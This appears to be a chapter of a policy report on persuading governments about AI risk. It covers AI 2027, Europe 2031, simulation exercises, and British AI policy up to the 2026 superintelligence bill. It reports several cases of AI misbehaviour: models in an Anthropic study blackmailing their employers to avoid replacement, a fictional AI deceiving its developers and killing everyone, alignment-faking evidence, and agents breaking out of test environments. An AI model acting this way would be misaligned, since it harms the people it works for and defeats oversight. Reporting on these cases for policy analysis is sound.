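García Martínez and Segerie both conclude that AI governance needs more advocates. The figure of 3.6 researchers for every advocate comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. In 2025 he estimated that AI governance work in the United States employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. The estimate is less exact than its decimals suggest, because many people do both jobs and counting them takes judgment. Green-Lowe also had a stake in the answer, because his own group had struggled to find funding.

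The ratio doesn't show what the right balance would be. García Martínez puts little weight on it, although she agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money. A comparison with the industry is perhaps more informative. She quotes Green-Lowe's count that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, more than five for every advocate in his estimate.

ControlAI's results support hiring more advocates, up to a point. Three people in Britain and one in Canada reached a large number of lawmakers, many of whom had never heard the argument, so a few more could probably reach most of the rest. British ministers, however, had already heard the argument in two Lords debates and one Commons debate, and had answered that existing powers were enough or that the country needed to stay competitive. More briefings of backbenchers would help persuade ministers only if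 they made those answers harder to give.

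## Scenarios, simulation exercises and demonstrations for officials

In a briefing like ControlAI's, a lawmaker has to take a series of claims on a visitor's word. Others who want governments to take advanced AI seriously have tried to make the claims easier to picture by writing them up as stories, running exercises in which officials play ministers or company heads, or showing officials an AI system misbehaving in a test. These methods have reached some very senior people, including the US vice president. Nobody has shown that they changed a government's policy on frontier AI, and some of the people they reached seem to have worried more about losing an AI race than about losing control of AI.

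### AI 2027 and its best-known reader

In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario for the next few years of AI. They predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They call the scenario their best guess, informed by trends, wargames and expert feedback.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research, so each system helps build a better one. China steals one of the models. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that a later model is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down with China only months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the committee decides not to slow down, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it decides to slow down, and people keep control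 of the AI, but a handful of them end up with enormous power.

Millions of people read AI 2027, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast about its sequel. Vice President JD Vance is the clearest case of a reader in high office. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

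*se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique posted on the LessWrong forum, uses this interview to argue that people took the story as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. One interview is weak evidence of how millions of people read the story, but it is easy to read it that way because the characters take risks out of fear of China.

No public record connects anything Vance later did to AI 2027. President Trump's order on reviewing powerful models came more than a year after the interview and soon after Claude Mythos had alarmed Washington, so Mythos is a likelier cause. Segerie credits AI 2027 with reaching some of the 100 to 1,000 people he thinks matter most, but in the same post he complains that people don't care when forecasters as good as its authors raise the alarm. Both could be true if officials read the story but didn't act on it.

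Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, thinks the power of such stories is bad for the world, although he has written a book of hypothetical scenarios himself. One of his examples is a story by Citrini Research about mass unemployment among office workers, which caused share prices to dip. No one has shown such a clear effect of AI 2027 on a government. Unlike investors, who can sell shares immediately, officials who believe a story have to persuade colleagues before they can act.

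Stories can also persuade people for bad reasons. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten events, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. An official who remembers the story as a forecast may stop listening when one of the events doesn't happen.

### A version for Europeans

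Eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published the scenario Europe 2031 in June 2026. They name AI 2027 as a major inspiration and say that Anton Leicht, who coined the term "awareness gap", heavily shaped the plot. *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) describes the scenario as a story of nearly 20,000 words about two Europeans. One works on AI policy at the European Commission and cannot get her superiors to take it seriously, while the other founds a successful company in Silicon Valley. In the story, the United States' lead over Europe in computing capacity grows from about 16 gigawatts to more than 200.

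In one scenario, Europe cannot run some of its key systems without American data centres by 2031. The US vice president demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips, and threatens to cut Europe off from the data centres if it refuses. The EU gives in. Europe has lost its leverage because its officials did not believe in AI's importance in the 2020s. If this is realistic, it matters when officials become convinced, because a government that is convinced late may no longer be able to do much.

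Europe 2031 says that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, but it deliberately limits its story to European sovereignty. It argues that Europe needs power of its own before it can reduce any of the risks. Its *Summary* (2026) calls for "the most ambitious political agenda in the history of post-war Europe". Among other things, it proposes that the EU deregulate the building of data centres and work with American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to build them on European soil.

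Those proposals divided people who agreed that AI was important. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Schaefer that Europe should not copy the American model, because of the consequences for safety. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thought that partnering with American companies would give Europe a false sense of security. Daan Juijn, a co-author, replied that few European companies can build data centres at the necessary scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres on its territory.

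Critics also disputed the story's portrayal of officials as ignorant. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe said that Commission staff "have a strong understanding of the technology", even if they are not engineers. Schaefer spoke to about a dozen people who work on European AI policy and concluded, with some caveats, that the cultural divide with Silicon Valley was real. Both may be right, because an official can understand how AI works and still expect much less of it than a Californian engineer does.

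Segerie recommends writing more stories like these, each for a different audience, but adds in a footnote that he isn't sure Europe 2031 did more good than harm. It was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles, but its influence will be hard to separate from that of events, because two days after it came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its latest model, Fable. Europe 2031 had predicted that Europe would lose access to frontier models only in 2029.

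### How a simulation exercise runs

In a simulation exercise, players make decisions and then deal with the consequences over a few hours. The best-documented exercise about advanced AI is Intelligence Rising. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) came up with the idea for it after joining a three-person role-play in 2017 "which did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

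The game usually has four to twelve players, in teams that represent technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. One member of a government team might be the elected leader and another the AI adviser. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose what to research and how to treat each other, openly or in secret, and an expert facilitator tells them what happens. The game uses cards and dice, and random events can upset the players' plans. It often covers 10 to 14 years and usually ends when somebody develops AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly. The facilitator then sums up with the players.

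*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told them that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. Officials would probably find such a warning harder to forget after causing the crisis in a game than after hearing about it in a briefing.

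Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games. Technology companies usually ended up in a race and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The designers chose the rules and the facilitators judged the outcomes, so these patterns are not independent evidence about the real world. A player who comes away convinced that races are dangerous may simply have absorbed the designers' assumptions.

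The game also takes four to five hours, or three if shortened. Ross Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that attempts at a much shorter version had failed, and that online players tended to get distracted by their email. He still hoped to bring the game to officials in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. The 2024 paper lists no government bodies among the clients.

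### Exercises with serving officials

The research institute RAND has had more success reaching governments, partly because its sessions last only two hours. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, and recommend a response to a crisis. RAND designs each crisis to be both an emergency and a sign of where AI is heading. Its "Day After" method dates from the 1990s. In the original form, players dealt with a future crisis, then returned to the present to discuss how the government should prepare.

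Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, cover ten exercises about the accidental release of a virus that AI helped create. Those ten exercises had 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and other experts. Rich Girven, who works on the project, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per session, that is about 700 places, or about 13 people per session.

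*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises for European officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet facing a crisis that AI had made possible. The total of 45 to 60 participants is far smaller than the number of people ControlAI has briefed, but they work inside governments, unlike most of ControlAI's supporters. RAND's European branch organised the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research centre Mila. Officials who distrust AI companies may find it easier to accept a warning from these organisations.

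In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) held a workshop on AI and national security with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) thanks staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit, for running two of the discussion groups. Civil servants were therefore already thinking about AI crises while Samuel Buteau was briefing Canadian MPs for ControlAI. It is hard to tell whether such exercises persuade governments that AI matters or result from that belief, because a government that gives up its officials' time for one presumably thinks the subject matters already.

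The clearest practical result comes from a narrower exercise in 2024, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA worked with companies and foreign partners to rehearse its response to an attack on AI systems. According to SecurityWeek, CISA planned to put the lessons into a guide to sharing information during such an incident, and to test the guide in a second exercise. It published the guide in January 2025. The guide needed no new law, and CISA had decided to produce it before the exercise. Exercises may be better at helping officials prepare for a danger they already accept than at convincing them of a new one.

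### Whether anyone measured a change of mind

No published study seems to have measured officials' beliefs about AI before and after an exercise. CSER says that it surveys Intelligence Rising players before and after the game and that publications will follow. But in 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their description of the game's effects on facilitators' impressions and called the survey study forthcoming. Facilitators can see how absorbed players are during the game, but not what they do at work a month later.

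Surveying people before and after an event is easy. In March 2026, organisers of a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, asked the audience the same questions before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers the 89 people, out of about 180, who answered both times. After the event, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. These people had chosen to attend, and the half of the audience who didn't answer both surveys may have thought differently. Surveying officials whose ministry had sent them to an exercise would be a better test, particularly if the organisers also surveyed colleagues who were due to take part later, for comparison.

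### Showing officials an experiment

Demonstrations can also correct the assumption that AI does only what its makers intend, which officials may hold even if they accept that AI is improving quickly. The British parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed were very surprised to learn that this assumption is wrong. In a 2025 Anthropic study of "agentic misalignment", researchers put models from several companies to work in simulated firms, then created situations in which a model could avoid replacement or reach its goal only by harming its employer. Models from every company sometimes harmed their employer, including through blackmail. Anthropic had not seen this happen in real use.

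Segerie now mentions the study in all his presentations to policymakers. He used to think there were already enough demonstrations of risk, but found this one a substantial improvement. An official can understand it without knowing how AI works, because everyone knows what blackmail is. It also covers several companies' models, so the official can't blame the problem on one careless developer.

A sceptical official can accept every result and still doubt that the models would behave this way in a real office, because researchers built the situation to tempt them. Even experts disagree about what such experiments show. Segerie recalls that AI safety researchers had broadly agreed that catching an AI pretending to share its developers' aims would be a reason to stop everything. When Anthropic published evidence of something like this, experts were debating within days whether it counted.

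The advocate Holly Elmore has set out three conditions for an event to change someone's mind about AI. The event has to provide information that the person already thinks would show AI is dangerous, the person has to recognise this quickly, and the event has to point to an obvious next action. The blackmail experiment that worried Neal Dunn at the June 2025 hearing met the first two conditions for him but didn't point him to an action.

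### Starting from what people already worry about

Seismic's report *On the Razor's Edge* suggests another route, starting from existing worries such as jobs or mental health. Segerie calls this "issue bundling" and admits that, if Seismic is right, much of the advocacy so far may have been wasted. He knows of almost no other systematic research on the question. Seismic's report is about the public, and officials may respond differently.

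Europe 2031 ties AI to a loss of sovereignty that Brussels already feared, which is in effect issue bundling. It is difficult to move people from a familiar concern to a less familiar one. At a recent G7 meeting, Segerie says, child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda. The ministers' declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of control. Concern about chatbots and children had evidently not carried over to superintelligence. Segerie would like researchers to find out what moves a minister's adviser from one concern to the other, which nobody seems to know yet.

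### Alarm without a request

The methods in this section could also persuade officials that AI is important and still backfire. Richard Ngo worries that raising alarm without concrete proposals feeds a race. This is part of his broader argument that campaigners sometimes bring about the opposite of what they want, which he calls pessimization. People who learn that a technology is dangerous also learn that it is powerful, and they may find their own uses for it. He suspects that many tests of dangerous capabilities will also help the companies racing to build AGI.

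Segerie replies that advocates can now make specific requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some American state laws. Another reply, *pessimization is just ordinary failure*, argues that campaigns mostly fail for ordinary reasons, and that looking for those reasons is more useful than supposing activism has a special tendency to backfire.

Ngo's mechanism seems to be at work in Washington. After hearing about superintelligence in June 2025, Ritchie Torres wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project. But Torres may have favoured a race anyway, and nobody knows what he would have said if the witnesses had made a different request. One of them, Mark Beall, had made specific requests. Europe 2031 is an awkward case for Segerie's reply because it made a specific request for more data centres. A request directs people's alarm, but campaigners who agree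 about the danger can ask for opposite things.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027* by the same team, uses a story to recommend a course of action. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement by AI. Rodriguez and Cox explain that superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious safety work. The plan depends on the two countries reaching that deal by 2029, so Dutch or Canadian officials who find it convincing still have to work out what their own governments could do.

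## The British government: from the 2023 safety summit to the 2026 superintelligence bill

As prime ministers, Rishi Sunak in 2023 and Andy Burnham in 2026 publicly warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. British governments can usually get their bills through Parliament, so neither man faced the obstacles that stalled the Senate leaders' draft in Washington. That makes Britain a good test of whether ministers' belief in AI's importance is enough to make a government act. Both men spent money and organised diplomacy, but by early December 2026 Britain had no law aimed at the companies that build the most powerful AI, although ministers had promised one in 2024.

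### What changed Sunak's view

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five broad principles for existing regulators to apply to AI in their own fields, and proposed no new law for the time being. Ten weeks later, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

The best-documented influence on Sunak in those weeks is a meeting in Downing Street on 24 May with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement afterwards, Sunak and the company heads listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The statement does not show what Sunak thought beforehand or whether the meeting changed his mind.

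Open letters are also public, but their effect is harder to trace. The letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development appeared a week before the white paper, too late to alter it. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk came out on 30 May, and Sunak responded that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. He announced the summit on 7 June. The timing is consistent with the statement having influenced that decision, but the three company heads he had just met had also signed it, so nobody can separate the statement's effect from that of the meeting.

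Less is known about what Sunak's advisers told him, because their advice is not public. Ian Hogarth, the investor who had warned of "God-like AI" in April, became chair of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce in June. Sunak had already announced the summit by then, so the appointment may have resulted from his change of view. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) quotes Hogarth praising Sunak's "bold vision" for AI safety. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, helped to prepare the summit.

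Sunak also had reasons unrelated to fear of AI for holding a summit. The summit gave Britain a leading role in a new field a few years after the country left the European Union, and it cost little.

Few MPs felt they understood AI's implications at that point. YouGov surveyed 108 MPs for Appraise between 3 and 31 May 2023, the month in which Sunak's position was changing. It found that 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. With so few respondents, either figure could be off by seven to nine percentage points. Neither figure measures how many MPs feared losing control of AI, and optimism does not rule out that fear, since Sunak was enthusiastic about the technology too. The survey suggests that a prime minister can change direction on AI before most MPs feel they understand it.

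Later evidence about MPs' views comes mostly from statements they have signed. About 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, had backed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. The signatories were not a representative sample of MPs, so the 7% cannot be compared with YouGov's figure.

### Bletchley and the institute

At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute to do the testing. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes the institute as the first body any state had set up to work on the safety of advanced AI.

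The institute is the clearest case of a British leader's concern producing something lasting. It needed money and scarce specialists but no vote in Parliament, because companies gave it access voluntarily. Like the tax reminder letters that Brazilian mayors adopted, it was within the government's existing powers, and few people stood to lose from it. In a briefing for a roundtable with officials two months later, GovAI and Demos (2024) wrote that Britain had "made a mark" on AI governance that year.

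Sunak stopped short of legislation. In a speech on 26 October, before the summit, he warned that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. But he said people need not lose sleep over this yet, and that Britain would not rush to regulate something it did not fully understand. The King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, came five days after the summit. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) notes that the Commons science committee and others criticised its lack of AI regulation.

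Sunak's choice was consistent with his stated belief that the danger was possible but distant. In February 2024 his government said that every country would eventually need AI laws, once the risks were better understood. A minister who believed this in 2023 could in good conscience fund research and leave legislation to a successor.

### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, according to Rough. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would come within the next year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. This was a modest proposal that both Kyle and his party had publicly committed to.

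The emphasis had changed by January 2025, when Kyle presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clifford had written. Kyle told MPs that AI was "set to define our shared future economic and social progress" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He plainly believed that AI was important, but he introduced the plan as a way to grow the economy and rebuild public services.

In February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Three days later, in Munich, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on crime and national security and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The *Guardian* reported that month, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the AI bill to stay close to the Trump administration. By June ministers planned to fold the bill into a larger one that would also cover copyright,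 delaying it by at least another year.

Ministers still worried about loss of control after the institute was renamed. Kyle called it potentially catastrophic in Munich, and the institute kept studying it. In September 2025, an MP reminded Liz Kendall of that warning at her first question session as Kyle's successor, as Westminster Brief records. Ministers then became more guarded. When an MP asked how the technology department defined loss of control, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied in March 2026 that the possibility "is taken seriously by many experts". In the answer, which is on Parallel Parliament, Narayan did not say whether the government shared the experts' concern.

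Ministers remained interested in regulation during these months, but much of their effort went into making it friendlier to AI companies. In January 2026 Kendall wrote to 19 regulators asking for plans to enable safe AI-powered innovation, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July, the minister replied that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's transcript. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give ministers one relevant power, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found that they had not used it by October.

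### The statement of 7 September 2026

By September 2026 Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Narayan had become a minister of state who attended cabinet. After AI agents broke out of several companies' test environments that summer, Narayan gave Parliament the government's fullest account of the danger so far. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. He wrote that there could be "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI's capabilities grew faster than people's ability to control it.

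The government responded by spending money and improving its defences. It committed £115 million to two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a team to respond to incidents caused by AI agents. Narayan also listed £210 million for the cyber security of public services and £90 million for the wider economy, and said he would consider whether codes of practice and technical guidance should cover autonomous AI more clearly. He did not propose a law on frontier developers or mention superintelligence.

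Narayan argued that existing good practice, combined with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. He meant this to put them in context, but it also strengthens the case for regulation, because publishing more guidance may not be enough if well-resourced laboratories knew about the precautions and still did not take them. Those laboratories included the government's own AI Security Institute, which had also reported an incident.

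Other politicians had already raised this. Three days before the statement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan had been asked much the same question in the summer, and he defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

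### A bill to ban superintelligence

The day after the statement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain and create powers to monitor and control work that might lead to it. It went much further than the emergency shutdown clause Sobel had proposed in the spring.

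The bill had almost no chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but guarantees the bill no further time. Bills from individual members very rarely succeed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, and members often propose them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel called the moment "an early warning shot" and wanted AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

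On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement on superintelligence, which he could pursue through the G20. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

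The letter shows that many parliamentarians will openly support a ban. ControlAI's milder statement had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, and the letter's much stronger demand attracted at least three-quarters as many. The signatories include 15 former ministers, some of whom may have held the same views in office but been unable to say so. Serving ministers must publicly support government policy, so the absence of their names is weak evidence of what they think.

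### The prime minister's warning

The government softened its language after its refusal. In mid-September a spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A week later Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions. Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

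Smith (2026), in the comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that in October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that is right, ministers wanted much more than they had offered Sobel in June. But Downing Street's summary of the bill on 30 November mentioned essential services, data centres and the reporting of attacks, and did not include any power over AI developers.

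Byrne's committee thought large gaps remained. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten. For example, the government had no legal right of access to models, no power to stop a dangerous one and no rule requiring companies to report incidents.

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of where this view came from. The AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham on the growing risks in a letter dated 29 November, which the government published (AI Security Institute, 2026). Two days before his appearance, he had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google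 DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

These were the same three men who had met Sunak in May 2023, but Burnham could also ask his government's own institute, whose staff had tested the models and had nothing to sell. This may have made their warning more persuasive, as it seems to have done for the caucus staffer in Zelizer's experiment. If so, the institute Sunak created because he was worried about AI helped to convince Burnham three years later. Burnham also suspected that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which must have made the briefing more vivid.

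Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and the Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. He promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" under which people would keep control of AI systems, developers would be open about risks, and independent experts would check their work. This partly met the parliamentarians' second request, but he did not propose a ban.

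None of this was a domestic law. On 2 December Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before legislating at home. Four days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and opposed even a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

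### Access to American models

According to Constantin (2026), Reynolds said he feared Britain would lose access to frontier models if it legislated. Officials worried more narrowly that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

Ministers had been making this argument about leverage since before the summer's alarms. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that American companies were the main providers of frontier models, and that Britain had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere to secure access and influence how companies develop the technology (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). In June another minister boasted that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief).

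Voluntary access lets the British government know more about frontier AI than almost any other government, which makes ministers more worried. But a company could withdraw that access, which makes ministers more reluctant to act on the worry. A government with no institute would have less to lose from a testing law, though it would be less able to enforce one.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That argument is strong only if companies would accept a test rather than give up British customers. They probably would if a rule only made the present voluntary tests mandatory, because the leading companies already submit to them. A ban on superintelligence would bind Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading developers, because its headquarters are in London, but Google could move the research to California. Britain would then lose the jobs and tax,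 and the world might be no safer.

Reynolds's objection is much stronger against Sobel's bill than against the rule Labour promised in 2024, though he applies it to both. Ministers who were convinced of the danger but lacked the power to regulate foreign developers would be expected to pass Labour's weaker rule and seek a treaty for the rest. Ministers have instead chosen to seek the treaty first, which makes domestic rules depend on negotiations that either the United States or China can block.

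### Washington and growth

Fear of offending the American government may explain more of the delay in 2025 than in 2026. When Kyle's bill stalled, the Trump administration was hostile to AI safety rules, and the *Guardian*'s sources gave this as the reason. By the time Reynolds spoke, the US government had restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's models and set up its own pre-release reviews, so British testing rules would have looked less unusual. But in November Trump was still telling foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation, and a British government that wants a G20 agreement has reason not to antagonise him.

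Growth policy lasted through all three governments. The 2023 white paper, the 2025 action plan and the 2026 letters to regulators all treated AI mainly as something Britain should encourage. For ministers who hold this view, a stronger belief in AI's importance can be a reason to regulate less, because the potential gain is larger. In September Narayan's statement on escaped agents began with economic growth and the determination that Britain should not watch "the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". But growth does not explain everything, because several of the committee's proposals, such as compulsory incident reports from a few very large companies, would cost the economy almost nothing.

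People who wanted a law also disagreed about which one. In a Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Holmes called for a bill covering every sector and protecting creatives and consumers as well as investors, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Sobel wanted a ban, and Byrne's committee wanted powers over testing, release and liability. Kingdon would recognise this difficulty, since ministers accepted the problem before anyone had settled on a solution. But the government had a workable proposal in 2024, and civil servants had spent months on it. So disagreement can explain why a bill took longer to write, but it explains less well why ministers dropped the simple version.

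The government's stated reasons for not legislating have changed more than the outcome. Sunak said it was too early to write a law, Kyle's colleagues wanted to align with Washington, and Reynolds feared losing access. Each reason may have been sincere and even correct at the time. But a country that depends on foreign companies for a technology it badly wants can easily find reasons like these.

### Who meets ministers

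Another explanation, from critics, is that ministers hear mostly from the industry. Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their supporters from October 2024 to the end of 2025, or about 35 a month. At the technology department, which led on AI policy, meetings with industry outnumbered the 28 with everyone else by 8.7 to one, which implies about 244 industry meetings.

These figures were compiled by people who want stronger rules on AI, and counting such meetings involves judgment. The government's published returns describe each meeting in only a few words. DSIT (2026), the technology department's return for late 2025, lists one of Kendall's meetings with Microsoft as an introduction to discuss the "UK Tech landscape", which may or may not have been about AI. Another of Kendall's meetings was with Universal Music Group about AI and copyright, and music companies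 are often on the opposite side from AI developers. The returns also list each organisation separately. DSIT (2025) has entries for Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on the same day in January 2025, all for the same series of talks on the action plan, so counting entries can overstate the number of conversations.

*Revealed*, a separate count by the campaigning news outlet Democracy for Sale, supports the same conclusion. It found that ministers had 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024. Senior officials had another 47, and ministers met two technology lobby groups 24 times, for a total of 161 meetings. The count covers fewer companies and does not single out AI, so its totals cannot be added to the 530.

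Even an exact count of meetings would not show what anyone said in them. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet technology companies, such as attracting investment to Britain and buying software for the state. But company heads have also warned ministers about AI. Sunak heard about existential threats from three of them, and Burnham asked two how worried he should be. Such conversations can make a minister more concerned about AI while also letting company heads influence the rules their own companies will have to follow.

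Some evidence suggests that companies helped shape the remedy. *Starmer’s race to AI-fy public services* (2025), by the campaign group The Citizens, says that Kyle invited Hassabis to "sense check" the government's AI policy, and that the group knows of nobody from civil society who was invited to do the same. Clifford's career shows how few people are involved. He helped to organise Bletchley, wrote the action plan and advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took what Onwurah's letter calls a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. No public evidence shows that Clifford or Hassabis argued against a law, and by then Anthropic's chief executive was asking the American government for one.

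## The 2025 US chip export tiers and the governments they sorted

British ministers hesitated to regulate partly because they feared losing access to American AI models. In January 2025 the US government had already shown other countries how much they depended on it, by sorting them into three tiers that determined how many advanced AI chips they could buy. Companies train and run frontier AI on these chips, so a government that expected AI to transform its economy had good reason to object to a limit on buying them. Several governments protested, but Anton Leicht argues that most of those affected barely reacted, and so cannot have understood what they stood to lose. Those that kept quiet may have had other reasons for doing so.

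### How the tiers worked

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, traces it to a weakness in earlier export controls. American officials feared that Chinese firms were getting round the limits on chip sales to China by renting computing power abroad or building data centres through shell companies. From 2023 the United States therefore required licences for chip sales to several other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, but some licences took months to negotiate. The new rule replaced much of this bargaining with standard quotas:

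- Tier 1 had essentially unlimited access. It consisted of 18 partners: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway and ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands.
- Tier 2 could import a limited amount of computing power up to the end of 2027. It covered most of the world, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, the Gulf states, and the other 17 EU members, such as Poland.
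- Tier 3 could buy no advanced chips. It included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and for them little changed.

The tier 2 limit was 790 million units of "total processing performance", which combines the number of chips with their computing power. Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, counts for about 15,830 units, so each country could import 49,901 of them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts their cost at roughly $1.25 billion. Newer chips are more powerful, so the same limit allowed fewer of them. The table gives CSIS's figures for the basic limit and for a higher one that individual companies could apply for.

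| Nvidia chip | Basic limit per country | Higher limit for an approved company, by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,901 | 319,874 |
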